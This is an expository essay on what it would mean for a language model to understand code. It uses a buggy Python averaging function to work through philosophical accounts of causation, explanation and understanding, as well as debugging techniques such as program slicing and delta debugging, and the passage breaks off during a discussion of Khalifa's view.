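# What it means for a language model to understand code

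## What is being asked when we ask whether a language model understands code?

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all asked whether language models understand code. Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and they can write, explain and repair software. People who depend on that software have reason to ask how the model produced it. The model might work out what a program does, or it might only predict very well what programs usually look like, and the resulting text can be the same either way. The answer depends partly on facts about the models and partly on what "understand" means, which philosophers disagreed about long before anyone built a language model.

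### How a language model works

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. In these layers, an attention mechanism lets each token's vector draw on the tokens before it, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" appeared earlier. Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

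A model's weights are the strengths of the connections inside it. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Its activations are the numbers that pass through its layers as it processes a text, so they change with every input. Researchers can record every activation, whereas a brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. If a model keeps track of anything while it processes a program, researchers would look for it in the activations.

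*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how models are trained in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. Post-training then refines the resulting "base model" with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. For mathematics and code, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as running a generated program against tests.

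The common remark that these models "only predict the next token" correctly describes the form of their output and the first stage of their training, but it leaves out the later stages and explains little about what happens inside them. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple objective can produce complicated ways of meeting it. Evolution, for example, selects for survival and reproduction, and animals end up defending territory and forming social bonds. This argument shows only that sophisticated processing is possible, so we need evidence about a given model to know whether it does any.

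Many current models are reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers also build software that lets a model plan and use tools. A model that uses such software to work towards a goal over many steps is called an agent, and a coding agent can usually run the programs it writes.

### A small program with a fault

A program's text is what the programmer writes, and it stays the same from run to run. When a computer runs the program, the program holds certain values at each step, and those values make up its state. The sequence of states over the whole run is the trace. The output is what the program hands back at the end. This Python function should average the positive numbers in a list:

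```python
def mean_positive(xs):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            total += x
        count += 1
    return total / count
```

The function goes through the list one number at a time and adds each positive number to `total`. The line `count += 1`, which adds one to `count`, stands outside the `if x > 0` block, so it runs for every number, positive or not. Given the list [4, -2, 6], the function goes through these states:

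| Point in the run | `total` | `count` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first number | 0 | 0 |
| After 4 | 4 | 1 |
| After -2 | 4 | 2 |
| After 6 | 10 | 3 |

The function returns 10/3, about 3.33, but the average of 4 and 6 is 5. The run ends without an error message, so only someone who has some idea what the function is for can see the mistake. A reader who goes by the function's name and general look, without following the run, will probably say it returns 5.

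### Kinds of understanding

Philosophers sort uses of "understand" by what follows the verb. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, linguistic understanding is competence with words and their meanings. Understanding-why is understanding why something is the case, such as why a house burned down. Objectual understanding is understanding a whole subject or system, such as politics.

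Each of these has a counterpart in code. Someone with linguistic understanding of Python knows that `+=` adds to a variable and that indentation determines which lines belong to the `if`. Someone with understanding-why can tell why `mean_positive` returned 3.33 for this list. Objectual understanding would cover the whole function, or a codebase of many thousands of lines, and how its parts relate to one another. Many philosophers hold that in such cases one grasps dependence, where one thing would differ if another did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates this with car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

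Linguistic understanding is rarely in dispute. A beginner can explain each line of `mean_positive` correctly and still not understand where the 3.33 comes from. A programmer can also have understanding-why without objectual understanding, for example by seeing exactly why one invoice came out wrong without knowing how the rest of the billing system works.

Researchers who study programmers had not settled what "understanding code" means when Wyrich (2023) reviewed their work since the 1970s in *Source Code Comprehension*. Most experimenters never defined comprehension, so it was whatever their tasks measured. The few studies that compared common measures mostly found that they do not correlate with one another. Wyrich proposes defining comprehension as a person's deliberate attempt to infer the meaning of source code, together with how far the attempt succeeds. In Wyrich's account, this meaning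 has at least three dimensions: what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. `mean_positive` returns 3.33, but presumably both the correct result and the one its author intended are 5.

Wyrich also recalls a distinction that Littman and colleagues drew in the 1980s between static knowledge, of what a program does functionally, and causal knowledge, of how its components interact during a run. They thought comprehension required both. In their study, programmers who systematically followed the data from one subroutine to another changed the program more successfully than those who looked only at the parts they thought they needed. Most people who ask whether a model understands code seem to want something close to this. Besides knowing the language, the model would need objectual understanding of the program, and understanding-why when the program misbehaves.

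### Which system, and which target?

*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science. It puts every question of this sort into the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding. Much of its advice is to specify which S and which T are meant.

They distinguish four levels of system. A base system is a general technique, such as language models as a class. (This differs from the "base model" that pre-training produces, which already has its weights.) A trained system is a particular model with its weights frozen. An embedded system is a trained system with access to outside resources while it works, much as a logic student has pencil and paper. A distributed system is the model and its resources taken as one unit. Its understanding need not reside in any single part, as when people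 ask what the scientific community understands.

It matters which of these we mean. Suppose three systems each report that `mean_positive` returns 3.33 for [4, -2, 6].

The first is a bare model that has to answer immediately. The right number came from activations computed in a few passes through its layers, without outside help. The model may have traced the code internally, or the answer may have come from a lucky guess or a similar example in the training text.

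The second is a model that writes out its reasoning. It can write "after 4, total is 4 and count is 1" and continue from there, so it doesn't have to hold the whole trace internally. Chen and colleagues count chain-of-thought prompting by a human as an outside resource, which makes the model an embedded system. Steps the model writes for itself are harder to classify, and Chen and colleagues concede that products that switch between reasoning modes blur their categories. It seems fair to count the written steps as part of the system, but any conclusion about understanding then applies to the model with those steps, and may not hold for the same model without them.

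The third is an agent that runs the function, so the 3.33 came from the Python interpreter, the program that executes Python code. The agent's report is good evidence that it can find out what a program returns, but almost no evidence that the model could have worked out the answer without running the function. Correct output would still be weak evidence of understanding if we counted the agent and interpreter as one system. An interpreter alone gives the right output every time, and hardly anyone would say it understands why the output is 3.33. The agent's next steps, such as which line it changes or which list it tries, are much better evidence of understanding.

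The target also needs to be specified carefully. It could be a single output, a function, Python, or programming in general, and success on one is weak evidence for a claim about the next. When the claim is broader than the evidence, Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing S or T until the claim matches the evidence.

### What understanding is and what merely indicates it

Even once we specify the system and what it is supposed to understand, accounts differ on what would make the claim true. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in the system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms, while on ability-based accounts it consists in what the system can do. Some philosophers would also require a certain history or conscious experience.

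Chen and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air friction, so EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right on a test where LOOK-UP gets 83%. Two scientists agree on every fact about the systems but prefer different ones. One takes the score to be all or part of what understanding is, and prefers LOOK-UP. The other takes the score to be indirect evidence of something internal, and prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time.

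Ability-based accounts need not favour the table. When the time requested is missing from the table, LOOK-UP fails but EQUATION succeeds, so anyone who cares about the ability to handle new cases can prefer EQUATION without looking inside it. Similarly, a system that stored the outputs of `mean_positive` for a million lists would do very well on those lists but fail on any other list.

Both kinds of account face problems. Defenders of ability-based accounts have to say how far an observed success extends. A model that predicts the output of a thousand short functions might be able to do so for functions in general, only for short ones, or only for ones like those in its training data. High scores can also come from training towards the test. Defenders of model-based accounts have to say which internal properties count towards understanding and find a reliable way to detect them. Encoding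 the right information isn't enough, either. We would hesitate to say that someone who constantly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded it.

The same test result can mean different things on different accounts of understanding. Correct answers about new programs may be part of understanding itself on an ability-based account, but on a model-based account they are only evidence of it, and a researcher would also want to look at the activations.

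### Three accounts of understanding why

Three views of what it takes to understand why the function returned 3.33 compete in what follows:

- On the knowledge-of-causes account, it is enough to know what caused that output.
- On the explanatory-grasp account, one must also grasp how the cause is related to the output.
- On the predictive account, whoever can reliably predict what the function returns understands it.

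None of these three accounts of understanding settles by itself whether to look at a system's internals or its behaviour. Knowing a cause or grasping something might consist of storing a representation or of being able to give the right answer. Prediction is more clearly an ability than the other two.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

People who argue about whether models understand may be talking past one another because they use the word in different senses. A short forum post, *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, argues that they are, and separates four claims that get run together. The first is that the weights encode an algorithmic representation of the thing in question. The second is that they encode a much more general ability to reason, which covers that thing. The third is that this ability comes with a distinction between one's picture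 of the world and the world itself, and the fourth is that it comes with slow, explicit, effortful reasoning. The author considers the first obviously true, wouldn't bet against the second, and doubts that the third and fourth have happened yet. Reasoning systems have since made the doubt about the fourth outdated, but the argument that the dispute is mostly terminological doesn't depend on that doubt. The author does admit to guessing at what other people mean.

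In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes testing such a charge by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. A dispute is verbal, roughly, when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. His standard example comes from William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel keeps the trunk between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree on how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they separate two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

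Suppose one programmer thinks a model understands `mean_positive` and another thinks it doesn't, but they have to argue without the word "understands". They could still disagree about whether the model would give 2.5 for [4, -2, 6, -1], or whether it could say that the bug does no harm when every number is positive. They could also disagree about whether it would find the misplaced line if all the variables had misleading names, or whether anything in its activations tracks the count as the loop runs. These are factual questions that experiments can help answer. If the programmers agreed on all such questions and still disagreed about whether to say "understands", their dispute would look a lot like the one about the squirrel.

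Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that the dispute is more than verbal because people need an answer to know when to trust a model. They imagine a doctor with an unusual case and a model's diagnosis who decides to avoid words like "understand". If she calls the model a pattern-matcher, she still needs to separate pattern-matching that follows how diseases actually work from pattern-matching that follows surface features. Past scores don't settle the matter, since a model that scores 95% on a test may have relied on shortcuts, and she cannot tell which past cases resemble this one without knowing what the disease is. Whatever she asks about instead, such as whether the model's answers would change as the disease changed, is something philosophers have already proposed as the mark of understanding, so she is still using the concept under another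 name.

The argument works well against dropping the distinction between understanding and parroting. It is weaker against dropping only the word, because Queloz and Beckmann themselves allow that the concept may return "in all but name". Their view is compatible with Chalmers's here, since the substantive questions remain without the word. One of them is which of the proposed properties justifies relying on a model, and agreeing on definitions will not answer it.

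A programmer has one advantage over the doctor, because running a function on a few more lists takes almost no effort. But nobody can run it on every list, and a run that returns 3.33 doesn't show that the function was meant to return 5.

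## What counts as a cause inside a program?

A programmer who says that the misplaced line caused the 3.33 talks about the line the way they might talk about a stone that broke a window. If understanding why the function returned 3.33 requires knowing the cause, then that understanding is possible only if programs contain causes. It isn't obvious that they do, because "the program" can mean two different things.

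"The program" can mean a run on a particular machine, where changes in the memory chips' charges cause other changes until 3.33 appears on a screen. This is ordinary causation. "The program" can also mean the abstract program, which the text defines whether or not anyone runs it. No events occur in the abstract program. Given the text of `mean_positive`, the rules of Python and the list [4, -2, 6], the result 10/3 follows from definitions, just as 207 + 86 = 293 does.

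The run and the abstract program nearly always agree. They can disagree when the hardware is faulty, but this is rare. Andreas Zeller reports in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* that he found one processor defect in twenty years of programming.

Neither the electrical events nor the abstract program seems sufficient for the knowledge-of-causes account. Very few programmers could describe the electrical events, and the description would be little help in repairing the function. The abstract program has the right vocabulary, such as `count` and `total`, but apparently nothing in it causes anything.

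### Causes as things one could change

According to interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, C causes E, roughly, if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. C doesn't have to push anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes an intervention as a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C. A randomised experiment is the standard example.

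On this view, a causal explanation tells us how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different. Woodward (1997) calls the questions it answers "what if things had been different" questions, or what-if questions for short. The answers also show which facts are irrelevant. The strength of the electric field around a charged wire would differ if the charge or the distance from the wire were different, but painting the wire another colour wouldn't change it. A man who takes birth control pills doesn't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either.

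It is easy to intervene on a running program with a debugger, a tool that pauses a run and lets the programmer read and overwrite variables. Suppose we pause `mean_positive` on [4, -2, 6] just before the return, when `total` is 10 and `count` is 3. If we set `count` to 2 and let the run continue, the function returns 5 instead of 10/3, so `count` is a cause of the output.

Over many lists, `total` and `count` tend to rise together, because longer lists usually raise both. But overwriting `count` doesn't change `total`, so watching runs alone could mislead us about whether one causes the other.

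To answer many what-if questions at once, let S be the sum of the positive numbers in the list, n the length of the list and p the number of positives. Then:

- faulty output = S/n
- intended output = S/p

For [4, -2, 6], S is 10, n is 3 and p is 2. Whenever the list contains a positive number, the faulty output is the intended output multiplied by p/n. Here that is 5 × 2/3, or about 3.33. Moving `count += 1` inside the `if` block fixes the bug, because `count` then ends up as p.

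| List | S | n | p | Faulty code | Repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, -2, 6] | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3.33 | 5 |
| [4, -7, 6] | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3.33 | 5 |
| [4, 6] | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| [4, 2, 6] | 12 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| [-2] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | division by zero |

Replacing -2 with -7 doesn't change the result, so the error depends on whether a negative number is present, not on its size. When every number is positive, n equals p and the faulty code returns the correct average. For [-2], in the last row, the faulty code returns 0, while the repaired code stops with an error because there are no positive numbers to average. The repair would look worse to someone who judged programs by whether they crash, but the fault had been hiding an omission in the code, which never specified what to return when there are no positive numbers.

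### Dependence that may not be causal

Interventionism works well for a program's run. It is harder to apply to the abstract program, because many philosophers now think that some explanations aren't causal. In Marc Lange's example, a mother cannot divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3, which is a fact of arithmetic. Another example is the puzzle of whether one can walk through Königsberg crossing each bridge exactly once. Euler proved that the answer depends only on how the bridges connect the parts of the city. People can build or demolish bridges, but once the arrangement is fixed, mathematics settles whether such a walk exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward has proposed that this is what makes such an explanation non-causal.

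By that standard, explaining the 3.33 from the text of `mean_positive` is also non-causal. We can change the list, but given the list and the text, the output follows mathematically. This leads to the objection that a theory of understanding based on causes covers the electronics but not the code.

One could reply that these explanations are causal after all. Michael Strevens argues that in the Königsberg case the mathematics represents a structure that limits what causal processes, such as people walking, can do. That fits the 3.33 fairly well, since the text describes how the steps of the run are connected. It fits impossibilities less well. The fact that 3 does not divide 23 doesn't seem to depend on any structure acting on a causal process, and the repaired function's trouble with [-2] looks similar, because no number is the result of dividing by zero.

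A better reply doesn't insist on the word "cause". The philosopher Jaegwon Kim held that explanations correspond to dependence relations in the world, and that causal dependence is only one kind. For example, the properties of a whole can depend on those of its parts. Similarly, Xanthippe's widowhood depended on Socrates' death, but no physical process had to travel from him to her to make her a widow.

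In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Stephen Grimm uses Kim's idea to widen the view that understanding is knowledge of causes. He borrows David-Hillel Ruben's example that St Francis was a good man because he was benevolent. His benevolence partly constituted his goodness rather than causing it, but we still understand why he was good by seeing how his goodness depended on his benevolence. Grimm thinks it is only a matter of terminology whether we call the object of such understanding "causes", in a broad sense, or "dependencies".

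Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, considers loosening his own theory in a similar way. Explanations would still have to answer what-if questions, but the generalisations behind the answers could hold for mathematical reasons. The strawberry example passes this test, since the mother would have succeeded with 24. The `mean_positive` example also passes, as the table shows.

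This doesn't refute the philosophers who think non-causal explanation is a separate kind, and Grimm doesn't try to settle that debate. But the distinction doesn't matter here, because someone who wants to know why the function returned 3.33 has to learn how the result depends on `count`, and how `count` depends on the list, whether or not we call those relations causal.

The move to dependence creates one difficulty, because equations can be read in either direction and explanations generally can't. If we know that `total` was 10 and the output was 3.33, we can deduce that `count` was 3, but the deduction doesn't explain why `count` was 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Kim's distinction between explanation as grasping logical connections among our beliefs and explanation as grasping connections in the world. In code, the two are easy to confuse because a deduction from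 the text so often follows the order in which the program runs.

The assignments in a program determine the direction of causation. Each one sets a variable's value using the values of others, so the result depends on `count` and not the other way round. Overwriting the result after the function has returned it would leave `count` at 3.

### How programmers isolate a cause

Software engineers have had to make these ideas precise enough to automate. Zeller divides the history of a bug into a defect in the code, an "infection" in the program's state and a failure that someone can observe. In `mean_positive`, the defect is the position of `count += 1`. The infection begins when the loop reaches -2 and `count` becomes 2 instead of staying at 1. The failure is the wrong result, 3.33.

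A defect doesn't always produce an infection, and on [4, 6] this one produces none. An infection doesn't always produce a failure either. If the rest of the software only checks whether the average is above 3, both 3.33 and 5 pass.

One way to trace such a history is program slicing, which Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, defined by what a program does. The programmer picks a statement and some variables. A slice is any executable program that one can get by deleting statements from the original, and that gives those variables the same values at that point whenever the original halts. For `count` at the return statement, this much of `mean_positive` is enough:

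```python
def mean_positive(xs):
    count = 0
    for x in xs:
        count += 1
```

The slice omits the test `x > 0` because the value of `count` doesn't depend on whether any number is positive. That missing dependence is the bug, and a slice of the repaired function would have to keep the test. Weiser mentions an earlier study in which experienced programmers sliced programs this way in their heads while debugging.

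Slices are often less helpful than this one. The slice for the value that `mean_positive` returns is the whole function, and slices of large programs are often not much smaller than the original. Weiser also showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice. If a branch runs a long computation that doesn't involve x and then sets x to 1, that assignment belongs in the smallest slice for the final value of x only if the computation finishes. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore tell whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible.

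Practical slicing tools therefore approximate. *Abstract Program Slicing* (2016) points out that a slice is defined in terms of behaviour, while the standard tools go by whether one variable appears in the definition of another. For example, they treat a variable assigned the product of x and y as dependent on y, even if x is 0 and changing y makes no difference.

Only experiments can show what caused a failure, and Zeller's method consists of them. A cause is usually defined as an earlier event without which the effect wouldn't have happened. This is too broad, since it makes electricity a cause of the 3.33. Zeller therefore looks for the smallest difference between the actual situation and the closest alternative in which the failure doesn't occur. For `mean_positive`, the answer depends on what we are allowed to vary. In the input, it is the -2. In the code, it is the indentation of one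 line. In the state just before the return, it could be `count`, but setting `total` to 15 would also give 5, and that seems just as small a change.

*Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) uses delta debugging, which looks for the cause of a failure by comparing a failing run with a successful one. Its main example is a short C program that crashed the GNU C compiler, which translates C into machine instructions. The algorithm repeatedly removed parts of the program and checked whether the compiler still crashed. After 21 tests, it had narrowed the cause to the characters "+1.0".

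But a compiler should be able to handle additions, so the fix had to be made in the compiler. Zeller's software next ran the compiler on two files that differed only in the "+1.0", and paused both runs at the same points. Midway through, the two runs' memory differed in 871 places. The software copied groups of these differences from the failing run into the successful one, let it continue and noted whether it crashed. After 44 tests, one relevant difference remained, an addition node in the tree that the compiler uses to represent a program. Shortly before the crash there were 1,224 differences, and 15 tests narrowed them down to one pointer that made the tree loop back on itself.

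These findings form a cause-effect chain. The "+1.0" led to the addition node, which led to the loop, which made the compiler recurse until it crashed. Breaking the chain anywhere would prevent this crash, so the experiments alone couldn't show which link was the mistake. A programmer had to judge that the addition node was legitimate and the loop wasn't, which requires some idea of what the compiler is for.

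For our small function, we could compare the run on [4, -2, 6] with the run on [4, 6]. Just before the return, `total` is 10 in both, while `count` is 3 in the first and 2 in the second. Delta debugging would single out `count` and would never try setting `total` to 15. But this depends on choosing a good comparison. The list [5] also gives the correct answer, 5, but with `total` at 5 and `count` at 1. Copying only `total` into the failing run gives 1.67, and copying only `count` gives 10, so we have to copy both to get 5. Zeller acknowledges that the successful run determines which causes the method can find.

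Lee, Binkley and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Program Dependence Analysis*, use interventions to measure how strong a dependence is. Their tool overwrites a value at one place in a program and records how often values elsewhere change as a result. In `mean_positive`, reversing the outcome of the test `x > 0` would change `total` on almost any list but would never change `count`. They also use these measurements to rank parts of programs by how likely they are to be faulty. On a standard collection of faulty programs, their ranking put 166% more of the faulty parts at the top than an established method that compares which code runs in passing and failing tests.

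### When the program's story is true of the machine

Talk of setting `count` to 2 assumes that something in the machine corresponds to `count`. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a condition for when a high-level description like this is true of a lower-level process. It treats a program as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from those of other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value, so once we set `count` to 2, it no longer depends on the list.

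Let H be the high-level model, with variables such as `count`, and L the low-level one, with variables such as the contents of memory cells. We need a translation τ from states of L to states of H, and a translation ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. The condition is that, for every low-level intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the low-level model after the intervention, and Run gives the resulting values. On the left, we change something in the machine, let it run and translate the result into the program's terms. On the right, we translate the change first and work out its effect from the program. The two results must match. For example, if we change the memory cells that store `count` to hold 2, the machine should end up in a state that translates as "returned 5", because 10/2 is 5.

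This condition connects the abstract program with the physical run. The equations for `mean_positive` describe mathematical dependence. When a machine satisfies the condition, the equations also describe what causes what inside it. A machine with a broken memory chip might not satisfy it. Geiger and colleagues assume that computational explanations are causal and note that some philosophers deny this. An interventionist has little reason to deny it as long as the explanation correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

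Their worked example shows that a high-level variable can be spread across several units of a network. A simple circuit takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if those two checks agree. A neural network of thirteen units computes the same function. In the layer just after the inputs, it takes two units together to represent whether the first two inputs match. One is active when the first input is larger and the other when the second is larger, so the inputs match exactly when the two units have equal values. Given the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the circuit outputs 0. If we then overwrite the two units with the values they would have had for a matching pair, the network's output switches to the one that stands for 1, just as the circuit's output becomes 1 if we change the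 result of its first check to a match.

Matching outputs alone would not show that two programs produce a result for the same reason. Suppose a version of `mean_positive` never stores a total, but keeps a running average that it updates after every number, counting negatives as 0. For [4, -2, 6] the average goes from 4 to 2 to 3.33, and on every non-empty list the function returns what the original does. Overwriting the counter just before the return would change the original's result but not this version's, which has no division left to do. "It returned 3.33 because it divided 10 by 3" therefore seems false of this version, though it is true of the original.

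Whether it is false depends on which translations we allow. We could define this version's "total" as its average multiplied by its counter. Setting "count" to 2 while keeping "total" at 10 would then mean changing both the counter to 2 and the average to 5, and the function would return 5 as predicted. A stricter condition, which Geiger and colleagues call constructive abstraction, rules this out by requiring a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable. The neural network meets the stricter condition, while the running average meets only the looser one.

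Philosophers have long worried that if we allow any translation, almost any physical system can count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues add that lax translations may lead us to credit a system with too many representations. Likewise, whether a language model's activations keep a count as it reads `mean_positive` depends partly on what we accept as a count.

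## Is knowing the cause enough for understanding why?

Suppose a colleague tells a programmer that `mean_positive` returned 3.33 because the line `count += 1` is outside the `if` block. She is right, and he has good reason to trust her, so he now knows the cause. On the knowledge-of-causes account, he therefore understands why the function returned 3.33, even if he never opens the file.

Grimm traces this account back to Aristotle. More recently, the philosopher Peter Lipton wrote that what we gain in coming to understand is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) found that most philosophers of science more or less took this idea for granted, while nearly every major epistemologist who had thought seriously about understanding had come to reject it.

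### What one has to know

David Lewis held that to understand an event is to possess information about its causes. Grimm points out that possessing the information can't be enough, because it may stay unconnected. A father may know that his son has just eaten peanuts and is breaking out in hives, but not realise that the peanuts caused the hives. Similarly, a programmer can notice where `count += 1` is, see the 3.33, and still blame the division.

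What the father lacks seems to be one more piece of knowledge, namely that his son is having the reaction because he ate peanuts. Lewis and Jaegwon Kim both thought of it this way. Kim even argued that anyone who takes explanations to correspond to real relations in the world must say that having an explanation is a matter of knowing some proposition to be true. This gives the propositional version of the account:

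> S understands why p if and only if, for some q, S knows that p because of q.

In our example, S is the programmer, p is the function's returning 3.33, and q is the position of the count line.

The main attraction of this version is that it doesn't require a special mental state called "grasping", which would then need explaining. It also fits the apparent similarity between understanding and knowledge. Hannon notes in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* that understanding why something happened seems to involve accepting some picture of why it happened, having good reasons for that picture, and getting it right, which closely resembles the traditional account of knowledge. Getting it right matters even when someone feels sure he understands. In one of Grimm's examples, someone finds the refrigerator warm, notices that the cord is unplugged, and thinks he understands why it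 stopped. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and somebody then pulled the plug for fear of fire, so he doesn't understand why it stopped.

Another argument comes from ordinary language (Sliwa, 2015, *Understanding and Knowing*). It sounds contradictory to say that a surgeon understands why a treatment works but doesn't know why. Some sentences sound bad only because they are odd to assert, and these usually sound better within a longer sentence that doesn't assert them. For example, "It's snowing and I don't know it" sounds odd on its own, but "if it's snowing and I don't know it, I'll need to come back for my boots" sounds fine. The sentence about the surgeon doesn't improve in this way, so Sliwa concludes that understanding why entails knowing why.

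Some philosophers deny even this, because they think someone can understand why something happened even when their belief about the cause is too lucky to be knowledge. Suppose a scientist learns the cause of a reaction from an instrument that is working properly but could very easily have been broken without her noticing. Duncan Pritchard thinks she understands why the reaction occurred but doesn't know why. Sliwa replies that we readily credit people with knowledge in similar circumstances, such as a detective who spots the decisive clue only because a spider walked over it. Hannon reports an experiment that supports this reply, in which Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2018) gave people stories about a woman who sees a chestnut burst under a blacksmith's hammer. In one version, heat from the anvil usually bursts the chestnuts first, and she happens to be watching the one time the hammer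 does it. Participants rated either her knowledge or her understanding, and the two ratings didn't differ significantly in any version.

So the claim that understanding requires knowledge looks fairly secure. The claim that knowledge is enough faces harder cases.

### Three people who take someone's word for it

In one version of Pritchard's most discussed example, a father and his young son come home to find that their house has burned down, and the fire chief tells them that faulty wiring caused it. The son believes the chief, who is a reliable source, but has no idea how faulty wiring might start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down, since he knows that faulty wiring caused it, but doesn't understand why it burned down.

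Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, also gives an example that does not rely on the person being a child. A chemist observes a reaction in her laboratory, and a colleague with specialist expertise tells her that the oxygen she introduced caused it. She is generally proficient in chemistry and knows what oxygen is, but she has no sound idea why it should have this effect on these substances. Again, Pritchard says, she knows why the reaction took place without understanding why.

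Alison Hills gives a moral example. Suppose that eating meat is wrong, and that a reliable authority tells someone so and says the reason is the suffering of animals under modern farming methods. She believes both claims on that authority, but when somebody asks her about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, she can't answer. In Hills's view, she may know why eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, because she can't draw the relevant distinctions or reach correct conclusions about similar cases. Readers who reject the moral premise can substitute Hills's later example, in which parents teach a child that giving to charity is right because we owe assistance to the very needy. The child may still not know what to say when the sacrifice is larger or the need less pressing. These examples concern reasons rather than causes in the narrow sense, but they still involve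 dependence.

Sliwa sets out the reasoning behind the house fire as four premises:

1. Father and son both know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring.
2. If they both know that, they have the same propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is so) about why it burned down.
3. If they have the same propositional knowledge about why it burned down, they both know why it burned down.
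4. The father understands why it burned down, and the son does not.

If all four are true, the difference between father and son isn't a difference in what they know, so knowing why something happened isn't enough for understanding why. Defenders of the knowledge-of-causes account have to reject at least one of the four.

### Perhaps the child just knows less

Sliwa rejects the premise that the father and son have the same knowledge. Before the chief says anything, the father already knows that people burn down houses for the insurance money, that they forget candles and fall asleep holding cigarettes, and that frayed cables spark. The son knows that people light some fires on purpose and that others just happen, as when lightning strikes a tree, but he may not have ruled out that a witch started this one.

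They therefore learn different things from the same sentence. When the father hears "faulty wiring", he can rule out arson, the candle and the cigarette, and he may wonder whether the fault was in a fuse or worn insulation. The son may learn only that nobody did it deliberately, and he may think faulty wiring means that a television exploded. Both know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, but the father knows much more about why it did. On Sliwa's view, his better understanding consists entirely in this extra knowledge.

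Sliwa also thinks that if the son really knows that faulty wiring burned the house down, he has some understanding of why it burned down, only less than his father. If we change the story so that the son has no idea what faulty wiring is, he doesn't understand why the house burned down, but he doesn't know the cause either. He knows only that it was something grown-ups call "faulty wiring". Neither version is a clear case of knowing the cause with no understanding at all.

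It sounds natural, though, to say that John knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why. If knowing were enough, this should sound contradictory. Sliwa suggests that "knows why" can mean only that John knows some sentence is true, and that putting "know" next to "understand" raises how much knowledge "understand" requires. She adds that if John knows why but doesn't understand why, it seems to follow that there is something about the fire he doesn't know. We should expect this if understanding is a matter of having enough knowledge.

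Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, reports that Sliwa later built this into the account, so that understanding why requires enough knowledge why, and how much is enough depends on the context. He objects that this leads to an infinite regress, because ruling out the possibilities that matter in a context requires knowing enough about the context to tell which ones matter. Knowing that much requires ruling out the possibilities that matter in some further context, and so on. I don't think Sliwa has to accept the first step. A person can meet a standard set by the context without knowing what the context is, just as a man can count as tall in a conversation about jockeys without knowing that the conversation is about jockeys.

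Palmira also objects to the argument from language. It may sound wrong to say that someone understands why without knowing why because speakers falsely presuppose that the two are the same. That is possible, but the same presupposition should make "he knows why but doesn't understand why" sound equally wrong, and it sounds much better. Sliwa's explanation of the difference seems more natural.

### Khalifa and the aeroplane wing

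Kareem Khalifa reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science. He challenges people who write about understanding to show that they have added anything to existing work on what it takes to know an explanation. As a first approximation, he proposes that S understands why p exactly when, for some q, S knows that q explains p. To know this, S must know that p and q are true and that some particular link between them is the correct explanatory one.

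Newman (2013), in *EMU and inference*, objected to this proposal, the "explanatory model of understanding" (EMU). Khalifa's *EMU Defended* presents the objection as a comparison of two people who both know that a difference in air pressure between the top and bottom of an aeroplane's wing explains why it can fly. The first has memorised this, and has no answer when asked how a hang-glider or a helicopter stays up. The second can see how to extend the explanation to these cases. Newman thinks the second person's advantage is a skill that no amount of factual knowledge would supply.

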